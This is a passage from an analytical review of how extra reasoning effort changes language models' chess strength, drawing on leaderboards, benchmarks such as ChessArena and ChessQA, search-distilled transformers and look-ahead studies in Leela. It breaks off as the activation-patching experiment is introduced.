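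| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 472 ± 202 (16) | 567 ± 247 (21) | 506 ± 219 (17) | 1250 ± 211 (18) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 457 ± 236 (13) | 307 ± 222 (17) | 735 ± 245 (14) | 1585 ± 223 (17) |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 188 ± 121 (45) | 516 ± 122 (82) | 681 ± 142 (52) | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 ± 152 (20) | 649 ± 132 (36) | 1866 ± 204 (27) | 1755 ± 250 (18) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 623 ± 143 (34) | 1963 ± 150 (51) | – |

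GPT-5.5 looks as if it gets worse between low and high effort and then recovers. The dip may be nothing more than chance. The difference of 145 points between low and high has a margin of about 161, and all four thinking levels are consistent with a constant rating of roughly 467. What the games do support is a clear step up from no thinking to low effort, followed by no detectable gain, even though the recorded cost per game rose from about $0.50 at low effort to $4.20 at extra high. (The leaderboard treats both costs as lower bounds, because some usage data is missing.)

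GPT-5.5 may still be able to use extra thinking time at chess. It was level with GPT-6.1 Sol in the Game Arena standings from the same month, but on the leaderboard GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort has 1740 (1471 to 2008, 9 games), over 1,200 points more than GPT-5.5 at its best. Something about the leaderboard's conditions probably holds GPT-5.5 back. It may have done less thinking there, since the $4.20 recorded for a whole game at extra high would pay for only about ten turns at its Game Arena cost of 40.5 cents per turn.

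Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at medium effort and 1963 at high effort, a difference far too large to be chance. A game costs about eight times as much at high effort ($2.19, compared with $0.26). Gemini 3 Flash's rating rises by a similar amount between low and medium effort, then levels off. Terra and Luna stay below 750 until the last increase in effort, which raises their ratings by 744 and 850 points respectively.

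Such leaps may partly reflect the missing anchors between 400 and 1628, but they are also to be expected because a game has many moves and one bad blunder can lose it. A model that ruins its position on 5% of its moves has a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without doing so. If longer thinking cuts the rate to 1%, the chance rises to 67%. A modest improvement in single moves can therefore change game results a great deal, but a model whose error rate is still high may improve without winning much more often.

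Research on mathematics offers a possible parallel to the decline in performance at the highest reasoning levels. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the best token budget for a set of competition problems ranged from 1,000 for the easiest to about 7,500 for the hardest. A 32-billion-parameter model was 54.2% accurate when its reasoning traces were 6,000 to 8,000 tokens long and 47.3% accurate when they were 12,000 to 16,000. Forcing the model to continue reasoning produced a similar decline.

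But harder problems also tend to produce longer traces, so a decline with length doesn't necessarily mean that the added reasoning did harm. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates these effects for two smaller models. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the traces still in progress improved by 8.5 percentage points in one model and 20.0 in the other, and fixed groups of traces followed across all budgets stayed level or improved. The longest groups were full of traces that had hit the token limit. In chess, too, a model that runs out of time or tokens before naming a move can be mistaken for one that reasoned its way to a bad move. Kolasani and colleagues, for example, encountered timeouts at high effort.

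### The strongest models, and what a game costs

Google's models hold the first nine places among language models on the leaderboard. This selection from the top of the table includes the best entries from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model and effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | $3.95 |
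| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 2150 | 1925 to 2374 | 10 | $0.15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 2124 | 1845 to 2403 | 6 | at least $0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 2101 | 1627 to 2574 | 1 | $8.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 | $1.13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 2025 | 1902 to 2148 | 36 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | about $2.09 |

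The order within this group is mostly unsettled. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating at high effort is based on one lost game, which isn't enough evidence to conclude that the model plays worse at high effort than at medium. Still, Carbon also led Game Arena. Its low-effort games cost about a twenty-seventh as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's high-effort games, for a similar rating. Apparently, a newer model can play as well with little thinking as an older one did only with a lot. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is the most striking exception to the value of thinking, with a rating of 1643 (1545 to 1741, 118 games) and no reasoning trace.

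The operator used survey data on people with both kinds of rating to estimate that Carbon's rating of 2243 corresponds to about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The operator also expects the models to perform below these ratings against people, because people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

A separate test from October 2026 gave a similar result for the leading Gemini model but very different results for two others. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games at high effort, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865 on a Lichess scale. The games began from two standard openings, and each model played both colours.

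| Model at high effort | Bhaskar and colleagues | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 (32 games) | 2178 (1973 to 2384, 18 games) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 (32 games) | 1587 (1416 to 1758, 23 games) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 (32 games) | 735 (490 to 980, 14 games) |

Bhaskar and colleagues put the median Lichess rating at 2470 for FIDE Masters, one of the lower master titles, and 2730 for grandmasters. On either estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro is well below a typical titled player.

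Chance and different anchors can't easily account for a gap of nearly 1,100 points in Luna's case. Bhaskar and colleagues write that a game with Sol often cost more than $15, while the leaderboard records at least $1.20. Longer games or missing usage data could explain some of that difference, but the "high" setting may well have produced very different amounts of thinking in the two tests, so comparing a model's results across tests by the name of its effort setting is risky.

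The same team also gave the models 1,000 positions from human games, and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least ten percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake with its first move in 89.0% of the positions, Sol in 86.8% and Luna in 73.6%. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the figures were 82.5%, 81.9% and 53.5%.

### The same positions at two settings

When a model plays whole games at different effort settings, it reaches different positions at each setting. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) avoided this by giving GPT-5 the same 1,500 positions at minimal and at moderate effort. A third were well-known opening positions, a third came from random legal play, and a third had the pieces on random squares. Stockfish graded the moves, and an illegal move counted as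 a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate cut its average loss by 72%, from 464 centipawns a move to about 128. This is the clearest evidence that longer thinking improves a fixed model's choice of move, though part of the improvement came from making fewer illegal moves. At minimal effort, 33.8% of GPT-5's answers were illegal, and the penalties for them, at 1,000 centipawns each, made up 338 of the 464 centipawns. At moderate effort, the average loss of 128 means that at most about 13% of answers could have been illegal.

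Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) also uses fixed positions and lets models think at length. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, generated 100 positions that appear nowhere else. Its program made the first six moves for each side at random, and a version of Stockfish set to a randomly chosen strength played on from there. Full-strength Stockfish then searched the games for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program discarded positions where the best move was to capture an undefended piece or to take a more valuable piece with a less valuable one. This process produced about one usable puzzle for every five games.

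A model receives the FEN and may write up to a million tokens before it submits its move, which must match Stockfish's exactly. To put the scores in context, five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles:

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 15 of 20 | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 10 of 20 | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 15 of 20 | not reported |
| 2000 (online rating) | 8 of 20 | 6.8 minutes |
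| 1700 | 9 of 19 | 6.5 minutes |

The best two scored 75%. But with 20 puzzles, that score is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, and the five players' scores don't follow the order of their ratings.

When Epoch published the test in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of 55 with 64.0%, 11 points behind the best two people. The true gap was probably a little wider, because AI models score 5.4 points lower on the 20 puzzles given to people than on the full set. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's score without an effort setting.

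Epoch AI released a second version on 14 October 2026 and reran every model it could. An outside audit had found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget without submitting a move, which the first version scored as a wrong answer. This penalised the settings that think longest. In the new version, a program gives the model a count of its remaining tokens and prompts it to continue if its reply breaks off. If the model uses up its million tokens, it must answer immediately at its lowest effort setting. Scores from the two versions are broadly similar but not strictly comparable, so Epoch no longer shows the old ones.

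### Do the returns diminish?

For engines they do, at least once the search is fairly deep. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network in the style of AlphaZero and tested it with different numbers of searches per move, each of which follows one line from the current position and evaluates where it leads. These ratings each come from 100 games against a limited version of Stockfish:

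| Searches per move | Rating | 95% interval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | 1608 to 1710 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 2400 to 2512 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 2875 to 2977 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 3065 to 3163 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 3206 to 3297 | 137 |

After the first hundred searches, each tenfold increase raised the rating less than the one before. Some of this slowdown may come from chess itself, because strong players draw more often and a rating has less room to rise. At the deepest setting, 56 of the 100 games were draws, compared with 24 when the network didn't search. Braun also ran more searches in parallel at the two largest budgets, which can make each search a little less useful.

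Engines can also improve unevenly with more search when they examine very few positions. In the list of opponents that Bhaskar and colleagues used, Stockfish's rating rises only from 1978 to 2085 when it examines 100 positions per move instead of 10, but reaches 2597 at 1,000 positions. Examining 3,000 positions adds another 241 points.

Language models differ in how much they gain from each increase in reasoning effort. Cost per game is a rough measure of how much a single model thinks at each setting. By that measure, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shows diminishing returns like Braun's engine. Its first step up in effort multiplied the cost by 2.3 and added 328 points, while the second multiplied it by 3.6 and added 165. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to level off after medium effort. Luna and Terra gained most at the last step, so they show no sign yet of diminishing returns. The leaderboard's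 intervals are too wide to show the shape of any one model's curve in detail.

Pleiss and colleagues do report diminishing returns, but they compare different types of position. GPT-5 at moderate effort spent about 3,400 tokens on a well-known opening position and cut its loss by 77%, or 22.5% per 1,000 tokens. On a position with randomly placed pieces, it spent about 17,000 tokens and cut its loss by 65%, or 3.8% per 1,000. They describe these figures as marginal gains, but each is the total gain divided by all the tokens, so we can't tell from them whether the last thousand tokens added less than the first. The order also reverses if the gain is measured in centipawns, at about 12 per 1,000 tokens on the familiar positions and 32 on the random ones.

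## Which mistakes does thinking remove?

At moderate effort GPT-5 lost far less per move than at minimal effort, but much of the improvement came from making fewer illegal moves, which raises a player's rating even if its planning is no better. To separate the two kinds of progress, it helps to split the choice of a move into four stages: knowing where the pieces are, working out which moves are legal, seeing short tactics (forced sequences that win material or give mate within a few moves), and judging which positions are better in the long run. The first two stages are bookkeeping, and the last two, calculation and judgement, are what people usually mean by planning.

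### One bad move, four possible causes

This position comes from *ChessArena*, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built. It is White's move:

`4k3/2R5/8/P6K/2p4b/2P2P2/P7/8 w - - 5 69`

White has a king on h5, a rook on c7 and pawns on a5, a2, c3 and f3. Besides the king on e8, Black has only a pawn on c4 and a bishop on h4. White's king is next to the undefended bishop and should take it. If a model instead gives check by moving the rook to c8, Black can block with the bishop on d8, where the king protects it, and White has missed the chance to win the bishop without losing anything.

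A failure at any of the four stages could produce this check, and an engine gives it the same grade in every case. The model may track the board incorrectly and place the bishop on e1, out of the king's reach. It may place the bishop correctly but wrongly treat h4 as guarded by Black, which would make the capture illegal. It may identify the capture as legal but miss that it wins a bishop, or that the check lets the bishop escape. Or it may get all of this right and still rate chasing the black king above winning a bishop.

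A small model that Liu and colleagues were training on chess analysed this position, with the legal moves listed in its prompt. Early in training, it described the rook check as the most forcing move. They conclude that it should have put winning material ahead of threatening the king, which would be a failure of judgement. But the model's text also suggests an earlier failure, to identify the king's move to h4 as a capture. It correctly placed the bishop on h4, then described the king's move there only as a step towards the centre or support for the pawns. A single move, even with an explanation, may not show which stage went wrong, so researchers also test the stages separately.

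### Reading the board and finding legal moves

Liu and colleagues count 13 language models and more than 800 games, though an appendix lists 15 models and a chart of how games ended covers 1,218. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. They play in four modes:

| Mode | What the model sees | What it may write |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | The board as FEN | Only the move |
| Blitz (non-thinking models) | The board as FEN | Reasoning if it likes, then the move |
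| Standard (thinking models) | The board as FEN | Reasoning, then the move |
| Blindfold | Only the moves so far, as a conversation | Reasoning, then the move |

In most games the prompt also lists the legal moves. A model that still can't produce a legal move after five retries forfeits.

Three further tests cover parts of the process. One gives the model a FEN and a square, and asks which piece stands there and what legal moves it has. Another asks for a move in each of 1,000 positions from ChessArena games and checks whether it is among Stockfish's top three. The last consists of 1,008 puzzles from Lichess, and a model must find every move of the solution to get credit. These are the results for four thinking models in Standard mode and four non-thinking models in Blitz:

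| Model | Names the piece | Listed moves that are legal | Legal-move rate, no list | Top-three move, list given | Puzzles solved, list given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking* | | | | | |
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 14.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Thinking | 100% | 99.9% | 90.7% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 8.4% |
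| *Non-thinking* | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 87.6% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.0% | 87.5% | 63.7% | 26.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 64.2% | 24.9% | 9.1% |
| *For comparison* | | | | | |
| Maia-1100 | – | – | 100% | 78.3% | 74.6% |
| Random mover | – | – | – | 14.8% | 0.7% |

Most of the non-thinking models identify a piece from a FEN nearly as well as the thinking models, but they are noticeably worse at working out how it can move. A whole turn is harder still, because the model has to get every piece right. DeepSeek-R1 almost never lists an illegal move for a single piece, yet it chooses an illegal move in 17.5% of full positions.

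Blindfold mode is a much harder test of board tracking, and thinking seems to help little there. Without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1's legal-move rate fell to 44.6% and Doubao's to 43.6%. The four non-thinking models averaged about 73%, higher than every thinking model except o3, which reached 86.9%. According to Liu and colleagues, the thinking models tried to rebuild the board from the moves and lost track of the position, while most of the non-thinking models largely guessed. GPT-4.1, for example, often moved the piece it had moved last, which is frequently legal.

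When Liu and colleagues asked models to reconstruct the board itself, DeepSeek-R1 got 5 of 100 positions right and Doubao got one. Doubao's trace for one long game keeps repeating the same pair of knight moves. In theory, writing down intermediate positions should make reconstruction possible, but a model still has to write them correctly. The limit of 16,384 tokens may also have left too little room for this in long games.

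### Brief reasoning with the model held fixed

The thinking and non-thinking groups in the table again contain different models. Bullet and Blitz allow a cleaner comparison, since the same non-thinking model plays once without writing anything and once with brief reasoning. Each cell gives the Bullet result, then the Blitz result:

| Model | Rating, list given | Top-three move, list given | Legal-move rate, no list |
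|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1583 → 1686 | 25.0% → 25.9% | 74.0% → 71.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1452 → 1654 | 22.5% → 26.1% | 75.2% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1369 → 1483 | 17.8% → 24.9% | 69.1% → 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1382 → 1553 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 16.1% → 26.7% | 56.3% → 63.7% |

Brief reasoning raised all four ratings, by an average of about 148 points, with a margin of about 78 if the ratings are independent. None of these models forfeited a game in Bullet, so fewer forfeits can't explain the gain. With the legal moves in the prompt, they lost only by checkmate. When they had to find the legal moves themselves, brief reasoning made three of the four models slightly worse at it. Brief reasoning therefore helped these models choose among legal moves but not find them.

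When a model plays without a list of legal moves, its rating can be almost useless as a measure of planning. DeepSeek-V3 played 48 Blitz games without the list, and all 48 ended in a forfeit by one side or the other. But supplying legal moves doesn't make a model good at chess. In LLM Chess, where models can ask for the list at any time, Kolasani and colleagues found that many still couldn't reliably beat an opponent that moved at random.

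No model in ChessArena beat Maia-1100, a chess engine that imitates amateurs. Maia-1100 won all 44 of its games against seven language models, 40 by checkmate and 4 by forfeit. These results are from 2025, and no model played more than eight of the games. By November 2026, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that compares models at several effort settings, had 20 language-model entries above Maia-1100, although some had played only a few games.

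### Short tactics

Only o3 clearly benefited from thinking on ChessArena's puzzles. It solved 97.9% of the easiest group and 1.4% of the hardest. The other three thinking models did little better than the non-thinking ones. When Liu and colleagues left out the list of legal moves, the non-thinking GPT-4.1 solved 15.9%, more than DeepSeek-R1 or Doubao. The scoring is harsh, since one wrong move fails the whole puzzle. Newer thinking models are much better at finding the first move, as Bhaskar and colleagues showed with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

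*ChessQA* compares thinking and non-thinking modes of the same model. Wen and colleagues wrote 3,500 questions in five categories:

| Category | Questions | What a question asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | Legal moves, checks, or the board after a few moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Patterns such as pins and forks |
| Short tactics | 900 | The first move of a puzzle |
| Position judgement | 500 | The engine's evaluation, from five options |
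| Semantic | 400 | The correct comment on a move, from four options |

Turning thinking on raised the overall score by an average of 14.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 41.7% to 51.8%, DeepSeek-V3.1 from 39.6% to 56.4%, and GPT-5 from 44.0% to 79.3%. GPT-5 used about seven times as many tokens to reach its higher score.

Short tactics was the hardest category. Models averaged 17.4% on it, and most scored under 20%. GPT-5 with thinking must have scored at least about 55%, because it reached 79.3% overall with 97% on structural questions and 40% on position judgement, and it would have needed that much on tactics even with perfect scores on motifs and comments. Tactics therefore probably contributed a good deal to its gain.

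Some apparent tactical errors come from misreading the board. Wen and colleagues found four common failures in GPT-5's wrong answers: misreading the position, getting the rules wrong, choosing the wrong move after sound analysis, and claiming that a question had no answer when it did. The first two are errors in keeping track of the game rather than in analyzing it, but the paper doesn't give the frequency of each failure.

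Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's, with thinking off, from 24.1% to 31.0%. Turning thinking on raised Gemini's score only to 29%. Up to 2.9 points of each gain from the list may be trivial, because one of the benchmark's 50 tasks is to produce that same list. Even so, the list helped Gemini about as much as thinking did.

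### Long-term judgement

Thinking helped GPT-5 least with position judgement. The model had to say whether Stockfish evaluates a position at about −400, −200, 0, +200 or +400 centipawns, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 40% with thinking. Unless it scored below 20% without thinking, thinking added at most 20 percentage points in this category, compared with an average of at least 38 in the other four categories. GPT-5 also thought longest about position judgement, using 14,823 tokens per question.

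This test is only a rough guide to long-term planning. A player can choose well between two plans without being able to estimate the engine's score for either, and some of these evaluations may depend on a tactic the model missed. In whole games, ChessArena's weaker models also often failed to turn a winning position into checkmate, and DeepSeek-R1 once overlooked a mate in one. Missing a mate in one is a tactical error, so wasting an advantage isn't necessarily a sign of poor long-term judgement.

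### ChessBench and a thousand-point disagreement

The website ChessBench has a measure aimed at bookkeeping, which it calls coherence. (It has no connection with the dataset of the same name that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, released.) The formula is:

coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move

The site's figures are taken second-hand from *ChessBench* (2026), a short paper that Anthropic's Claude wrote about them in July 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, at 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.810, Claude Fable 5 at 0.764 and o3 at 0.716. Gemini's score means that at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. Even a model whose moves are legal 99.7% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on the leaderboard at high effort, would make an illegal move in about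 one 60-move game in six.

The paper argues that models play weakly mainly because they lose track of the board, rather than because they choose poor moves. The ratings don't fit this very well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third for coherence but first for strength. The paper also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. The 8% must have an unusual cause, because every version of Claude Opus on the leaderboard had a rate of at least 85% without a list.

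ChessBench rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, while the leaderboard gives it 2178. Different anchors can produce such a gap without any disagreement about chess. For example, ChessArena puts o3 at 1948 and Maia-1100 at 2220, and the leaderboard puts them at 1334 and 1628. The scales are about 600 points apart, but o3 is just under 300 points behind Maia on both. ChessBench and the leaderboard don't line up in this way:

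| Model | ChessBench | Leaderboard, best entry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 2178 | +1029 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1015 | 2018 | +1003 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1100 | 1889 | +789 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 | +119 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 523 | −596 |

If only the anchors differed, the last column would be roughly constant. The treatment of illegal moves could explain part of the mismatch. The leaderboard lets a model try again after its first illegal move. If ChessBench ends the game there, as the paper assumes, a model that forfeits 19% of its games can score at most 81%, so its rating can't be more than about 250 points above its opponents'. This limit would greatly lower a strong model's rating if its opponents were weak, but the same forfeits would lower it by only about 70 points if they were equally strong.

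Effort settings may matter too, and GPT-5.5 does surprisingly badly on the leaderboard. ChessBench places it 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, much closer to the 70-point gap in Game Arena. The paper doesn't report effort settings, opponents or anchors, so its description of Gemini as a novice depends on treating 1149 as a human rating.

### How much of the gain is bookkeeping?

ChessArena's single-move test gives a rough estimate of how much of the thinking models' advantage comes from making fewer illegal moves. Without a list of legal moves, the four thinking models chose a top-three move in 40.6% of positions on average, and the four non-thinking models did so in 20.4%. Their legal-move rates were 89.2% and 67.0%, so among legal moves, about 45% and 30% were in the top three. If the non-thinking models matched the thinking models' legal-move rate and nothing else changed, they would reach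 about 27%, which closes a third of the gap. If the thinking models' legal-move rate dropped to the non-thinking level, they would lose half of their lead. Making fewer illegal moves thus accounts for between a third and a half of the difference, assuming that the positions where models break the rules are no harder than the rest. When the prompt included the list of legal moves, four-fifths of the gap remained.

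The share was larger for GPT-5 in the experiment by Pleiss and colleagues. The model gained 336 centipawns per move when it went from minimal to moderate effort, and at least 210 of those (about 62%) came from lower penalties for illegal moves. That figure depends on how heavily the test penalised illegal moves and on its high proportion of random positions.

The leaderboard also records how often each model's first attempt was legal. Its ratings show large gains both with and without an improvement in legality:

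| Model and change in effort | Legal first attempts | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking to high | 90.1% → 96.2% | 835 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, medium to high | 95.2% → 99.7% | 1,340 |
| GPT-5.1, no thinking to high | 96.1% → 99.7% | 943 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium to extra high | 98.3% → 98.3% | 683 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high to extra high | 98.4% → 98.5% | 850 |

GPT-5.1's small gain in legality could decide many games. If two illegal moves lose a game, as under FIDE's rules, a model that moves legally 96.1% of the time would forfeit about 47% of 40-move games, while one that does so 99.7% of the time would forfeit fewer than 1%. Terra and Luna gained hundreds of points with almost no change in legality, so most of their improvement must have come from choosing better moves. Avoiding illegal moves seems to account for much of the gain when a model starts from little or no thinking,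 but very little once nearly all its moves are legal.

These estimates probably understate bookkeeping's share, because a model can choose a legal move using a calculation that includes an illegal one. Liu and colleagues describe an opening position in which Black had just captured a pawn on d4. When the prompt listed the legal moves, Qwen3-235B immediately played a pawn move. Without the list, it wrote out an analysis and developed its bishop, which Liu and colleagues consider the better choice. But it rejected the usual knight recapture partly on the grounds that Black's queen could then take on d4. That capture was illegal, since Black's own pawn on d6 blocked the queen on d8. The bishop move still counts as a success in the legal-move rate, and any loss an engine found in it would count as a planning error.

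## How well can a model play without writing anything down?

Some chess networks play better than the leading thinking models without writing anything. One language model from 2023 also outranks many thinking models while writing only its next move. Strong play therefore doesn't require written reasoning. But as Ciancarini and Pareschi note, strong moves alone aren't evidence of planning, so it also matters whether these networks look ahead within their layers.

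### Compressing a search into a network

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of Stockfish's search a transformer could absorb in training. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. Each search produced one estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. The 15.3 billion searches would have taken one processor about 24 years.

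The transformer receives a position in FEN and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. It assigns a probability to each of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%, and training shifts probability towards the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate. The network's estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it puts 70% on a bin near 60% and 30% on a bin near 40%, its estimate is about 54%. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

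This procedure does not examine the opponent's replies. Suppose capturing a knight would lose the queen to a recapture. Stockfish finds the recapture by searching and gives the move a low score. The network is trained only on the position, the move and the score, so it has to learn what such captures have in common. The search is done for training, and the network uses what it learned in every later game. Leela Chess Zero, an open engine in the style of AlphaZero, similarly trains its network to predict how often a tree search visited each move.

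Memorizing positions can't explain the results. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, played every move of the solution correctly in 95.4% of the 10,000 test puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in the training data. The network's Lichess blitz (fast-game) rating against people was 2895, above the grandmaster median of 2730 that Bhaskar and colleagues give.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament, with 400 games between each pair of players:

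| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, full engine | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, full engine | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

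Search still makes these networks much stronger. It adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's network and 566 to Leela's. The transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it should score only about 9% against that version.

Networks with more layers also tend to solve more puzzles, as one would expect if each layer performs one step of a longer computation. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, one with 2 layers solved 54.7% of a puzzle set, one with 8 solved 79.5% and one with 16 solved 81.3%. But one with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2, and going from 16 layers to 32 brought no further gain.

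### Where play without search fails

Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer's rating was 2299, almost 600 points lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two ratings may not be comparable, because people and programs play in largely separate pools. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Another possible reason is that people often resign when they are losing, while programs play on, so the network has to finish the win.

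The network struggles to finish won games. In one position, it could force mate in three moves or in five. Both options fall in the highest bin, so the bins don't distinguish between them, and the network chose the slower mate. On its next turn it evaluates the new position afresh, with no record of the line it was following, so it may switch to a different winning plan. Repeated switching can lead to a draw, or even a loss if the network makes a mistake. Its input also omits the earlier moves, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw.

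The team used outside help for both problems. A program recognized moves that would complete a repetition and set their value to 50%. When the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. The network therefore earned its rating of 2895 with help in completely won positions from Stockfish, an engine that searches. This doesn't undermine the puzzle results, but it does show that a written plan could help a player remember on one move what it intended on the last.

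### A language model that continues game records

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct in September 2023. It continues a piece of text instead of replying in a conversation, and users soon discovered that it could play chess. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it the start of a game record, with a heading that named Garry Kasparov (rated 2900) and Magnus Carlsen (rated 2800) as the players, followed by the moves so far. The model predicted the next move as it would predict the next word of an article. It played at least a few thousand moves, all of them legal.

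In November 2026, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was still the highest-rated non-thinking model on the leaderboard that compares effort settings. Its rating of 1643 was almost 1,000 points above the best entry with thinking switched off and about 300 above OpenAI's o3, a thinking model. Every language model rated above GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct came out in November 2025 or later.

However, the model predicts a plausible continuation of the game record, which sometimes differs from playing well. When White opened with the "Bongcloud", a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move, the model replied with the same joke, as people often do. Carlini also took puzzle positions from real games and constructed legal games that reached the same positions through absurd moves. The model was about half as good at solving the puzzles after the absurd games as after the real ones. The absurd moves may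 have led it to predict the moves of weak players, or they may have made it lose track of the pieces. Either way, its choice of move depended on how the position arose, which a planner looking at the board could mostly ignore.

Why other language models of the time played so much worse was a puzzle in itself. The blogger Dynomight tried 13 of them against Stockfish's weakest setting, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did far better than the rest. The forum post *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists four candidate explanations:

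- Large models learn chess from text, but training them to follow instructions destroys the skill.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct saw more chess games in training.
- Its architecture differs in some way that helps.
- Different kinds of training data compete with one another.

The first explanation can't be right as it stands, because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had itself been trained to follow instructions. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that Dynomight later put more weight on the chat format. Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct by giving it three worked examples and having it repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. The skill had apparently survived chat training, but ordinary chat prompts didn't bring it out.

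Willison also points to OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's training data included game records, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher. It is only a guess that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was trained on similar data. Game records can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 is rated just 6 on the leaderboard after 204 games. But the two accounts are compatible, because a model may need many good games in training to acquire the skill and a prompt that resembles a game record to use it.

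GPT-4o played better with Dynomight's repetition trick, which had it copy out the earlier moves before choosing the next one. The trick falls between writing and not writing, because the model produces text but no analysis. The copying may have helped the model reconstruct the board or made the conversation look more like a game record.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers have to examine its internal activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the activations of a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They switched off the engine's search, so the network chose each move in one forward pass, and it still reached a Lichess rating above 2600. The network represents each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what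 it stores about a particular square.

The experiments used puzzles in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though no piece has moved there yet.

The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also removed those that the full network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the correct line in those puzzles. About 22,500 remained.

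The main experiment, called activation patching, has three steps:

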